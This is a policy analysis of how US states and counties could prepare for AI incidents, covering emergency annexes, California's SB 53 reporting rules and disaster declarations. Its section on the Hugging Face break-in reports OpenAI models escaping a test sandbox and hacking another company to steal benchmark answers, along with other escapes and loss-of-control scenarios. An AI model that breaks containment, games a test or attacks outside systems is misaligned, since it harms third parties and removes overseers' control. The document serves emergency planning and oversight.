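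States have no federal model to follow. Wasil, Smith and colleagues recommended in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) that the federal government write plans for specific AI scenarios, with triggers for activating them and clearer duties for each agency. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, reports that no federal plan covers an AI system crossing a dangerous capability threshold. In a RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no shared framework among governments and developers for analysing the risk.

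The partners are also unfamiliar. An emergency manager probably has a number for the power company's control room, but not for the person at a cloud provider who can switch off a customer's machines at night. FEMA and CISA argue that a cyber plan saves time because people don't have to work out during the incident whom to contact and who is responsible. A plan should save time in the same way with AI developers and data centre operators, which most counties have never had to work with in a disaster.

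Finally, ordinary annexes lack some of the necessary actions. Gruetzemacher divides the response to a loss of control into containment, which stops the AI system from operating freely, and threat neutralisation, which removes it. Officials have to remove the system before they lift containment, or it will be free to operate again. Repair crews, by contrast, normally restore service as soon as they can.

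Under Colorado's cyber plan, the state's IT office faces a similar dilemma on a smaller scale. It decides whether to stop an intrusion at once or let it continue while investigators gather evidence. If an AI system is copying itself, each hour spent gathering evidence could make the eventual shutdown larger. Officials would decide faster if they had already agreed who makes that choice.

### The case against

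Existing emergency operations plans already cover most of the consequences of an AI-enabled disaster. CPG 101 describes terrorism as "a motivation rather than a mode of attack". Fire crews and medics treat a deliberate explosion much as they would an accidental one, so FEMA limits the terrorism annex to special matters such as investigation and the danger of a second attack. AI is likewise often a cause of a disaster or a tool for producing one.

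Responders may also not know that AI is involved. FEMA and CISA warn that emergency managers may be well into dealing with the consequences of a cyber incident before they realise it is one. They would presumably take even longer to learn that an AI model had carried it out. If officials could use an AI annex only after someone confirmed the cause, they would not have it in the first hours, when confusion about roles does the most damage.

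The number of annexes also tends to grow. The Mississippi Emergency Management Agency has 32 (16 functional, 8 incident and 8 support), and some overlap. Logistics has both a functional annex and a support annex, and shelters have a support annex although mass care is already a function. Federal rules can require more. According to FEMA's *Planning Guides*, recipients of its Emergency Management Performance Grant have needed an annex on distributing supplies since 2019. Someone has to keep each annex current and train people to use it, and in a small town that person probably has another full-time job.

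Even a new plan can contain old material. The governors' association lists Arizona's cyber plan as one of the four written after the final version of the national cyber plan came out, yet Arizona took its risk levels from a 2010 draft. A description of what AI models can do might be wrong within months. FEMA recommends reviewing a plan after every use, major exercise, change in the law or change of elected officials, but governments with few planners will struggle to keep up.

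The last objection is more a reason to choose an annex's contents carefully than a reason not to write one. A list of people who can order a shutdown should stay accurate for longer than a list of dangerous capabilities. The other objections are harder to answer, and their importance depends on the disaster.

### Trying it on a power failure

Suppose again that someone uses an AI model to black out the county of 60,000 people for four days in January. On the first evening, the emergency manager knows only that the power is out. She opens the operations centre under the base plan and turns to the power outage annex. FEMA advises planners to leave grid repair out of this annex and concentrate on managing the effects of an outage that lasts days or weeks. Staff follow the mass care annex to open the schools that have generators, and nurses use the medical annex to find people who depend on oxygen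 at home.

The next day, the electricity company reports an intruder in its control system. The manager uses the cyber annex to call the state's IT agency and the police. Specialists then follow the usual order of analysing the attack, containing it, removing the intruder's access and restoring the systems. These steps often overlap, because specialists may discover another compromised machine while cleaning the first. The manager needs a realistic estimate of how long the work will take, even if she doesn't understand the technical details.

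On the third day, investigators conclude that an AI model did most of the hacking. The manager should now expect the intruder to try again quickly through another account, so she asks the company to keep crews at the manual controls after the power returns. She also warns neighbouring counties whose utilities use the same software. Police may want records from the model's developer. Shelter, fuel and medical care continue as before.

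An AI annex would have contributed perhaps a paragraph of guidance to this response, and that paragraph belongs in the cyber annex, which the manager already has open. A county with no power outage annex would do better to write one than an AI annex, because the county would also use the outage annex after an ice storm.

### Trying it on a loss of control

In the second scenario, federal officials phone the state at three in the morning. An AI system is running outside its developer's control, with copies in a private data centre in the state and possibly on other machines. No service has failed yet, but the officials want the state's help to isolate the data centre, and they may ask for power and internet cuts across two counties.

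The duty officer can open the operations centre under the base plan, but the existing annexes give little guidance after that. The cyber annex refers the officer to the state's IT agency, whose authority may stop at the state's own networks. The officer still needs to check that the call is real, find somebody who can disconnect the data centre, and learn whether that person needs a court order, a governor's order or only a request. An hour spent on these questions could matter more here than in a slow emergency, because Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

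If the authorities cut the power, the county can use its power outage and mass care annexes as it did in January. This time, though, its crews must leave the power off even though they could restore it. Somebody has to tell them when it is safe to turn it back on, and residents who can see that nothing is broken will press them to do it sooner. Hospitals and water plants will ask for exceptions. Every building that reconnects to the internet may give the AI system a way back, so the officials who grant exceptions need technical advice as well as a list of patients.

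The right response also depends on the kind of incident. Operators could reset Gruetzemacher's automatic cut-offs for accidents fairly quickly, starting the machines in a restricted "safe mode" while they look for faults. Against a system working to evade its controllers, officials would keep each measure in place until they verified that the threat was gone. A county that is told only that there is an "AI incident" can't tell whether to plan for a few hours without power or a few weeks.

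Existing annexes therefore leave gaps in this scenario, mostly at the state level, since counties do not need to identify a runaway AI system or negotiate with a cloud provider. A county's power outage annex needs a page on what to do when authorities have ordered the outage, covering how to verify the order, who can grant exceptions and who can end it.

The scenario may never happen in this form. Gruetzemacher's framework is a conceptual proposal for catastrophic cases, and no state has had to use it. Smaller incidents are more likely to test an annex. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), a RAND paper by Jackson, suggests that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life as agents spread through complex systems. A state could activate its annex at a low level for these, much as it might for a minor cyberattack, and correct the phone numbers and procedures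 that prove wrong.

### AI in China's emergency system

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

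A Chinese national standards committee, TC260, followed in September 2025 with guidelines for emergencies at generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and they follow the four phases of China's general emergency law: prevention, monitoring, response and rebuilding. The committee fitted AI into a procedure officials already use for natural disasters and public health emergencies.

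The committee wrote the guidelines for companies that provide AI services, so they would be of limited use to a mayor whose clinics had lost power. Zhang and colleagues also find that China's AI rules mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes, and that its measures for preventing an AI emergency are still underdeveloped. The national listing gives Chinese officials a reason to prepare that American emergency managers mostly lack, but someone still has to decide who would do what.

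### What a short annex would contain

A state could cover the gaps in an annex of a few pages. The annex should be part of the emergency operations plan, where the agencies that handle shelter, power and hospitals will see it. The table is a rough sketch of its contents, using FEMA's four parts for a hazard annex.

| Part | What the state would write |
|---|---|
| Policies | Who can order state networks, private computers or power lines disconnected, and under which law |
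| Situation | Services that could fail and for how long; assumptions that the cause is unknown at first, that email and phone calls may be false, and that neighbouring states may need help too |
| Concept of operations | Levels of activation, how to verify a request, and how to decide when to restore service |
| Responsibilities | A lead and a deputy for each main job, with contacts at utilities, AI developers, cloud providers and data centres |

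The state would have to choose its triggers carefully, given that experts have not agreed on a threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a scale of warning levels that runs up to 5, at which control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrective measures don't work. The institute placed the incidents of summer 2026 at level 2. These levels describe how AI systems are behaving in general, so they could prompt a state to check its contacts, but they can't tell it whether a particular county is about to lose power. For that, officials could use events they can observe or confirm:

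| Level | Trigger | First actions |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | A credible report of an AI system outside its operators' control, with no known effect in the state | Confirm the report with a second source; alert the IT agency, police and utilities; test the backup phones |
| Partial | The system is active on computers in the state, or federal officials ask for help to contain it | Bring the lead agencies together; isolate affected state systems; warn hospitals and water plants that outages may follow |
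| Full | Essential services fail, or authorities order a shutdown | Open the operations centre fully; use the power outage, mass care and medical annexes; control when service returns |

If services fail before anyone suspects AI, the state should activate its existing annexes first and the AI annex later. Officials should not delay opening shelters while specialists argue about the cause.

Virginia's division of labour would suit the annex. The IT agency could lead the technical work, the state police could lead the investigation, and the emergency management agency could handle the consequences for residents. The governor would still need one person to settle conflicts between the agencies, since investigators may want to leave a machine running that technicians want to switch off. If the federal government took over containment, the IT agency would become the state's liaison with it, and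 the emergency management agency would remain responsible for shelters and hospitals.

The procedure for restoring service deserves the most detail because it differs most from normal practice. The annex could require a named official to approve each restoration in writing after hearing from the technical lead, and it could list the hospitals, dialysis centres and water plants that would get electricity first. Some of them could probably run safely with power but no internet connection, which would let a county keep people alive without undoing the containment.

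FEMA allows planners to withhold sensitive information when they publish a plan, so the state could keep the contacts and technical details in a restricted attachment. Someone should call the listed phone numbers every few months and keep a printed copy. At the yearly review, planners should move anything that would help in an ordinary cyberattack or blackout into the annexes for those events, where more people will use it.

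## How warnings about AI reach emergency agencies

An annex with activation levels helps only if someone tells the duty officer that something has gone wrong. Public bodies have spent decades building channels for reporting storms, epidemics and cyberattacks. When an AI system gets out of a company's control, the earliest signs are usually in that company's own records. The first state law requiring AI companies to share those signs took effect in January 2026.

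### Warnings about older hazards

The invented county's flood warnings start with river gauges, which send their readings to a government agency, the National Weather Service. Its forecasters issue a watch when flooding is possible and a warning when it is happening or about to happen. They can send the most serious warnings straight to mobile phones, and they brief county emergency managers. A river warning gives a place, a time and the expected water height, so the manager knows which road to close.

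Health officials depend more on reports from doctors and laboratories. State laws require both to notify the health department when they find a disease on an official list. Many states also require them to report unusual clusters of illness, so officials can hear about a new disease before anyone has named it. States pass the information to the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which sends alerts back to health departments and hospitals.

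Governments and utilities mostly warn each other about cyberattacks through information-sharing centres. A city that finds malicious software on its network can send the details to the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warns other members without naming the city. Membership is voluntary, and a victim may keep quiet on its lawyers' advice. Now that federal funding for MS-ISAC has ended, California's state cybersecurity centre, part of Cal OES, offers local governments free membership. The offer appears on the Cal OES web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which also directs AI developers to their reporting portal.

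Even a good warning channel can fail at the last step, when officials notify the public. CBS News' *California audit finds gaps in emergency alerts during Eaton and Palisades fires* (2026) describes a state audit that found gaps in how officials notified people during the Los Angeles fires, even though wildfire is a very familiar hazard in southern California.

No public instrument detects AI incidents the way a gauge detects a rising river. An engineer at an AI company may notice that a model has accessed a computer it shouldn't have, but the company has reasons not to report it, including lawsuits, trade secrets and embarrassment. The victim of a break-in can see the intrusion but often can't tell whether an AI model is involved or whose it is.

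### What developers must tell California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires companies that train frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Legislators chose Cal OES late in the process. A State Assembly analysis from the summer of 2025 lists the attorney general as the recipient of the reports, and a later Assembly analysis lists Cal OES.

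| Report | Sender | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | Any frontier developer | 15 days after discovery | Cal OES |
| Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Any frontier developer | 24 hours after discovery | An appropriate authority with jurisdiction, such as the police |
| Summary of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Cal OES |
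| Incident report from a member of the public | Anyone | None | Cal OES |
| Anonymised summary of all incidents reviewed | Cal OES | Yearly from January 1, 2027 | Legislature and governor |

Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review reports from the public. An incident report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it in a "short and plain statement", and state whether it came from the company's internal use of a model. The law does not require the developer to identify the places or services in danger, which a county emergency manager would ask about first.

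The 24-hour report may also bypass Cal OES. Suppose a developer discovers that its model gave expert help with a chemical attack that killed sixty people, and that the attacker is about to strike again. The developer can comply by calling the FBI or the local police, which is sensible because they can make an arrest and Cal OES can't. But Cal OES might not hear about the second attack until the police call, or until an ordinary report arrives up to two weeks later.

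Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- harm results from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- a developer's loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deception against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

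A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The threshold was 100 deaths in the Assembly's summer analysis, and legislators lowered it before the bill passed.

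Only the deception clause covers an event before anyone has been harmed. This weakens the 24-hour rule, which applies to a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk. If a runaway model is about to shut down a hospital's power, the developer may have no incident to report under the loss-of-control clause until someone is hurt. The rule would then help officials protect everyone else. But one reason for the law stated in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) is that authorities should be "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks", and waiting for an injury delays that warning.

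The reporting deadlines are also long for this hazard. In AISI's November test, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network in a median of 15.4 hours. If a developer took the full 24 hours to report a similar attack on a real utility, the break-in would probably be complete before the report arrived. The 15-day limit is suited to giving the state a considered account it can learn from.

The quarterly summaries may be more useful for early warning than the incident reports. Companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and may never release some of them. A state planner who read the summaries could learn what kinds of attack will soon be possible and revise the assumptions in the state's threat assessment. However, the law limits access to people with a specific need to know, and each company decides what to assess and how much to include in its summary.

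### The break-in at Hugging Face

The law had been in force for about half a year when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, pieced together the incident from the two companies' statements and a research paper. OpenAI was running a hacking test with a model's safeguards switched off. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The model broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then got into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers instead of solving the tasks.

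Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Its staff could see that an automated agent had done it but did not know which model the agent was running. OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that the agent was its own. Hugging Face therefore went at least five days without knowing the source of the intrusion, and a county would be in the same position if a model broke into its water district.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models were involved in the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. Politico reported that the Hugging Face incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported in September that state officials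 took the same view.

The reason is fairly clear from the definition. OpenAI arguably lost control of its models, but the definition covers only loss of control "causing death or bodily injury", and no injuries were reported. The damage was far below the $1 billion threshold. The clause about model weights concerns access to the developer's own model, but OpenAI's models attacked another company's systems.

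It is less clear whether the deception clause applies. The models did get around OpenAI's controls, and the test was meant to measure whether they could exploit known flaws, not whether they would escape. But finding a hole in a sandbox is not obviously deception. The developer would also have to conclude that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer for the state could argue that it did, since a model that breaks into a company nobody told it to attack might do the same to a power utility. Under the law, the developer makes the initial judgement, and it has little reason to read an unclear clause broadly.

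Whether OpenAI's models had been released probably mattered less. SB 53 requires each report to state whether the incident came from internal use of a model, so its reporting rules allow for such incidents.

Counties lost little by not getting a report in July. Almost none of them depend on Hugging Face for an essential service, and a manager who heard about the break-in could have done little more than ask the IT office whether any county software downloads files from Hugging Face. The case matters because the same definition would exclude a similar break-in at a water utility until somebody was hurt.

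Another escape followed in September, when an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Because the model's access was limited and there was no known victim, this escape would be even harder to fit into California's definition than the July break-in.

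The state had to use other means to get information. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued the company on November 16, claiming that a lack of safeguards led to the attack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). A lawsuit may make companies more careful, but it is far too slow to serve as a warning, since Bonta filed this one four months after the break-in.

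### Proposals to widen the law

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Constantin reported that it was the first major AI company to do so. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, also linked the request to the July break-in. OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and wants developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, by which it means conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information".

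OpenAI's wording would cover the Hugging Face break-in but fits emergency managers' needs badly because it describes a data breach. A model that got into a pumping station and switched off the pumps would have bypassed security controls, but it might not have touched any confidential information. The states found when they wrote their cyber plans that a data breach and a failed water supply require different agencies to respond. The amendment would be much more useful to counties if legislators replaced "and" with "or" and added interference with essential services.

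Pho reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, regrets the narrower law and thinks the state should have kept to his earlier bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. It would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and to be able to shut their models down.

*Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed by California Governor Newsom on September 18, cites apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security protocols, "at times independently and at times collectively". Newsom ordered agencies to speed up work on two new laws, under which outside organisations will assess AI models for safety and AI auditors will have to meet state standards. He also convened a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and consider how companies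 and the state could shut down a dangerous model.

The state's Government Operations Agency published the recommendations in November, after consulting the experts and Cal OES. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists them. The state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing at every stage of a model's development, and widen incident reporting. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and it could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

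These are proposals, and most of them would need legislation. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the Legislature will decide whether to adopt them. Until then, Cal OES will keep receiving reports under the 2025 definition. The governor's announcement mentions "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If few of those met the definition, Cal OES's first yearly summary could include few incidents.

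If developers had to report every time a model tried to leave its sandbox, Cal OES might receive hundreds of reports irrelevant to counties, and staff could miss a serious one. Health departments deal with this problem by setting different deadlines for different diseases. California could do the same by asking for an immediate call when a model has reached an outside system that runs an essential service, and a monthly list of all other incidents.

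### Other states and the federal government

California, New York and Illinois are the three states that require safety frameworks and incident reports from AI developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with the other two.

New York moved in the opposite direction from California on who should receive reports. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to report incidents to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The agreed version requires developers to report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred. It also gives oversight of developers to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. It was due to take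 effect on January 1, 2027.

New York's officials should get warnings sooner than California's, but from a financial regulator that does not run shelters or talk to water plants every day. The regulator probably has more experience of questioning companies than an emergency agency does, but it would need a standing arrangement for reaching the state's emergency managers at night. California avoids that step when the report goes to Cal OES, its emergency agency.

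Federal law could still displace these state systems (preemption). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't cancel a state law, and Newsom was still complaining of "inaction by Congress" in his September order. Duball reported in October that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had laid out, but a voluntary framework does not override a state's requirements. In November, California was collecting reports under SB 53 and planning to ask for more.

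SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer could then comply by following the federal rules, even if these do not require it to report to California. This would spare companies duplicate paperwork, but Cal OES might have to wait for a federal agency to pass on the reports. Before designating anything, Cal OES could ask for a written promise that it would receive copies.

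Counties can't solve the problem with their own rules, because SB 53 also preempts new local laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A county could still ask an AI company based there for a contact number and an informal promise to call.

### The analysis of threats to infrastructure

Incident reports cover events that have already begun. A separate California law, SB 896 (*Government Code section 11549.65*), directs Cal OES to analyse, "as appropriate", potential threats to critical infrastructure from the use of generative AI, including those that could lead to mass-casualty events. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images or computer code. The governor receives the full analysis, and the Legislature receives a high-level summary every year.

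Newsom (2024) wrote when he signed the bill that Cal OES had been working with frontier AI companies to analyse risks to energy infrastructure, and had brought power companies together to share information about threats and security strategies. He told the agency to do the same with water providers next and the communications sector soon afterwards. This is a good order for emergency planning because water plants fail when the power does, and both need communications to recover.

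Little of this work seems to be public. In August 2026, Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* listed nine reports for 2025, on subjects such as earthquake warnings and cybersecurity in schools. None was identified as a summary of AI threats to infrastructure, and the page listed no reports for 2026. A summary could have gone to legislators without appearing on the list, and the words "as appropriate" give the agency some latitude over the analysis itself.

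County planners need an estimate of how many days an AI-enabled attack could keep the power or water off. Cal OES could publish one without describing the attack. Planners can use the estimate without knowing which substation is easiest to hack, and there are good reasons to keep such details from attackers. California's planners are choosing hazards for the next state mitigation plan until the end of December, and they could include the estimate in it.

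### Whether Cal OES can act on a report

Someone at Cal OES has to read each report, judge how serious it is and decide whom to tell. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list the triage of incident information among the choices California faces at the start of implementation. They also conclude that the state will need to ensure that government gets enough information about serious incidents. The report came out in November, ten months after developers' duties began, so the process is probably still taking shape.

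Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to manage their risks and disclose how they do it, and public bodies check the companies' claims. A report that arrives after 15 days still serves that aim, because legislators can use it to write next year's bill, but it is too late to help a county trying to keep its water running.

Cal OES has about 1,900 positions, and in March 2026 the governor's budget proposed only two more, with $618,000 a year, for its work on SB 53. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) shows that the same budget proposed three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations, and eight positions for the Justice Department's work on SB 53. Legislators had not yet approved any of these figures. SB 53's fiscal analysis had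 left out Cal OES's costs because of late amendments.

Two people can run a portal and read quarterly summaries, but they can't staff a desk around the clock or investigate what a company tells them. The reporting rules also don't expressly allow Cal OES to demand a developer's logs. Cal OES has an advantage over a new office because its cybersecurity centre and emergency staff already know the utilities. It has also begun to hire from the field. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works there.

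A duty officer without AI expertise could sort most reports by asking whether an essential service could fail, where, and whether the danger is still active. The July break-in would have been a low priority on all three counts, but an uncontrolled AI agent in the network of a company that sells pump controls to forty water districts would be a high priority, even if it had not yet done anything.

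### From Cal OES to a county

SB 53 does not require anyone to notify counties of an AI incident. Cal OES or the attorney general may share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", but the law does not list local governments. Before sharing a report, officials must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The reports are also exempt from public records requests, so a county could not obtain one that way.

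In one hypothetical case, the invented county of 60,000 people is in California. On a Monday morning, a developer finds that one of its models has copied itself to rented computers and used a stolen password to enter the county water district's network. Nobody is hurt. The company has until the Tuesday two weeks later to tell Cal OES if its lawyers see deception and a higher risk of catastrophe, but they may decide that the company has nothing to report if they see no deception.

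On Wednesday the pumps stop, and a hospital patient is injured as a result. The loss-of-control clause now applies, and the developer must notify an authority within 24 hours of discovering that the incident poses an imminent risk. It calls the FBI, which may call Cal OES, which may call the county. By then, residents have been calling 911 about dry taps for a day.

Residents' calls will probably be a county's first warning in many AI incidents. California's roughly 450 dispatch centres take more than 25 million calls a year, according to the Senate committee. Cal OES is moving the dispatch system from four vendors to a single statewide provider after reports of lost and misrouted calls. Committee staff warned that a failure at that provider could be a concern, especially while the first 23 centres to switch rely on it for both their main and backup systems.

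Cal OES could shorten this path without a new law by writing a warning in its own words, leaving out the developer's name and anything about how the model works. For example, it could tell every water district that uses a certain remote-access product to disconnect it and run the pumps by hand for three days. This warning would give a county what it needs and reveal few secrets. It would probably not count as passing on the report, although the agency's lawyers should settle that before the first emergency.

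The cybersecurity centre that directs developers to the reporting portal also enrols local governments in MS-ISAC, and it could warn members about AI through the channel it already uses to warn them about malicious software. Another 2025 law requires the centre to produce a playbook for sharing information about AI and cybersecurity. The centre would also need phone numbers for the emergency manager and the water district's night operator in case email is down.

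This would work only when a developer knows that something is wrong. If a criminal downloads an open-weight model and runs it on his own machines, no company is in a position to notice. The best early warning a county can get of such an attack is a call from the most recent victim.

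## Emergency declarations and powers

An emergency declaration temporarily allows some of the most useful responses to a warning that would otherwise be illegal. For example, a county could buy generators without inviting bids, or a governor could assign soldiers to work on a city's computer network. Legislators wrote most declaration laws with storms, fires and riots in mind, so the help available after an AI-enabled disaster depends partly on how well the disaster fits the laws' definitions.

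### What each declaration releases

A mayor or county board can usually declare a local emergency without anyone else's approval. The declaration typically lets officials skip normal purchasing rules, close streets, impose a curfew and ask the county and state for help. It doesn't last long; in Minnesota, for example, a mayor's declaration lapses after three days unless the city council extends it.

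A governor's emergency declaration can suspend state regulations, release disaster funds and activate the National Guard. It also lets the state request help from other states through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which covers "technological hazard" and man-made disasters as well as natural ones. State definitions of an emergency vary, but many are broad. California's list includes cyberterrorism and ends with a catch-all for other conditions. Texas added "cybersecurity event" to its list in 2019. A governor could probably declare an emergency over an AI-enabled blackout with little difficulty.

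Federal help is less certain, since the president alone decides. The Stafford Act allows two kinds of declaration, an "emergency" and a "major disaster". According to FEMA's training page *Stafford Act*, a president may sometimes declare an emergency without a request, but may declare a major disaster only when a governor or tribal leader asks.

### "Emergency" or "major disaster"

An emergency is "any occasion or instance" in which the president decides that federal help is needed to save lives, protect property and public health, or avert a catastrophe. Almost any AI scenario with victims would qualify. A major disaster must be a "natural catastrophe" or, "regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion", and it must do enough damage to justify major disaster aid.

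Until 1988, the definitions of an emergency and a major disaster both ended with "other catastrophe", according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026). President Carter had declared emergencies for the buried chemical waste at Love Canal in 1978 and the arrival of Cuban refugees in 1980, and the controversy over those decisions led auditors to ask Congress to clarify the law. Congress kept the definition of an emergency broad and narrowed the definition of a major disaster.

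The type of declaration determines what federal aid can pay for. A major disaster declaration can fund reconstruction, grants to households and projects to reduce future damage, as well as food, shelter and medical help, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stafford Act and Selected Federal Recovery Programs for Civil Unrest*. An emergency declaration mostly covers the immediate response. After a four-day blackout, a county with only an emergency declaration might get help with shelters and drinking water but no money to replace wrecked pump controls.

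The table applies the definitions to some scenarios planners hear about. The entries are one interpretation of the statute, and a president could decide otherwise.

| Event | Emergency | Major disaster |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker uses AI to cause an explosion at a chemical plant | Fits | Fits, because the cause of an explosion doesn't matter |
| An intruder opens a dam's gates and floods a town | Fits | Fits, for the same reason |
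| A cyberattack cuts power for four days | Fits | Probably fails, unless fires or floods follow |
| An attacker releases a toxic gas without an explosion | Fits | Probably fails |
| An attacker releases a contagious pathogen | Fits | Arguable, given the COVID-19 precedent |
| Authorities cut power to contain a runaway AI system | Fits | Probably fails |

The Congressional Research Service report *Stafford Act Assistance and Acts of Terrorism* (2019) warned that some terrorist attacks might not count as major disasters because of the weapon used. The 1995 Oklahoma City bombing qualified as an explosion, but a vehicle attack would not qualify. The report listed several remedies, including a wider definition and more generous loans and household aid under an emergency declaration. Congress has not changed the definitions since 1988.

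Governors' lawyers look for a fire or flood to support a request for a federal major disaster declaration. After the 1992 Los Angeles riots, the federal government provided money under a major disaster declaration for fire. The Congressional Research Service found that all later requests over civil unrest failed, partly because the definition of a major disaster doesn't include unrest and partly because the damage usually fell below the cost threshold. Damage from a cyberattack could also fall below the threshold, since most of the loss is staff time and interrupted services rather than damaged buildings.

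Meeting the definition of an emergency or major disaster doesn't guarantee a federal declaration. President George H.W. Bush refused to declare an emergency after the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil in 1989. President Clinton refused to declare a major disaster after TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in 1996, killing 230 people.

A state that is refused a declaration can still get other kinds of federal help. When President Carter turned down Missouri's request over the deadly heat wave of 1980, he told FEMA to coordinate the response, and other agencies' programmes paid for fans, air conditioners and electricity bills. Without any declaration, FEMA also led the planning for emergency services before the year 2000, in case computers misread the date and failed in many places at once. But when FEMA helps without a declaration, the agency leading the federal response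 normally has to reimburse it, and nobody is obliged to repay the county.

### How governors stretched the system to cover cyberattacks

Colorado was the first state to declare an emergency over a cyberattack. Governor John Hickenlooper signed the declaration on March 1, 2018, about a week after ransomware hit the state's transportation department. The declaration brought in the National Guard and gave the state's emergency managers a formal role in a response that the IT department had been handling.

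Louisiana followed on July 24, 2019, when Governor John Bel Edwards declared a statewide emergency after cyberattacks on several school districts. The declaration gave the districts help from specialists in the National Guard, the state police and the state technology office. Three weeks later, ransomware hit more than twenty local governments in Texas, most of them small, through a company that managed their computers. Governor Greg Abbott raised the state's response to its second-highest level. State teams provided help that few of the local governments could have hired on their own, and had every site ready for recovery within about a week.

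Saint Paul needed both city and state government to respond to a cyberattack in 2025. On July 29, the mayor declared a local emergency and Governor Tim Walz activated the National Guard's cyber specialists. The city shut down its own network to contain the attack, and some of its systems were out for weeks.

A month later, Nevada seems to have managed without a declaration, even though ransomware had hit the state government itself. The Nevada Independent's *As crippling cyberattack against Nevada continues, Lombardo says 'we're working through it'* (2025), written on the fifth day of the attack, mentions none. Governor Joe Lombardo set up a website and expanded a telephone help line, and the motor vehicles department waived late fees, all of which a state can do under its ordinary powers. A state also employs its own specialists, so it needs a declaration less than a small county does.

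There were at least three more cases in 2026. Malware hit Suisun City, a California community of about 30,000, early on Friday, August 7, according to TechSpot's *A California city just declared an emergency* (2026). It disrupted 911 routing and police and fire dispatch, and the city declared an emergency on Saturday, according to CBS News' *Northern California city declares emergency after malware disrupts 911, public safety systems* (2026).

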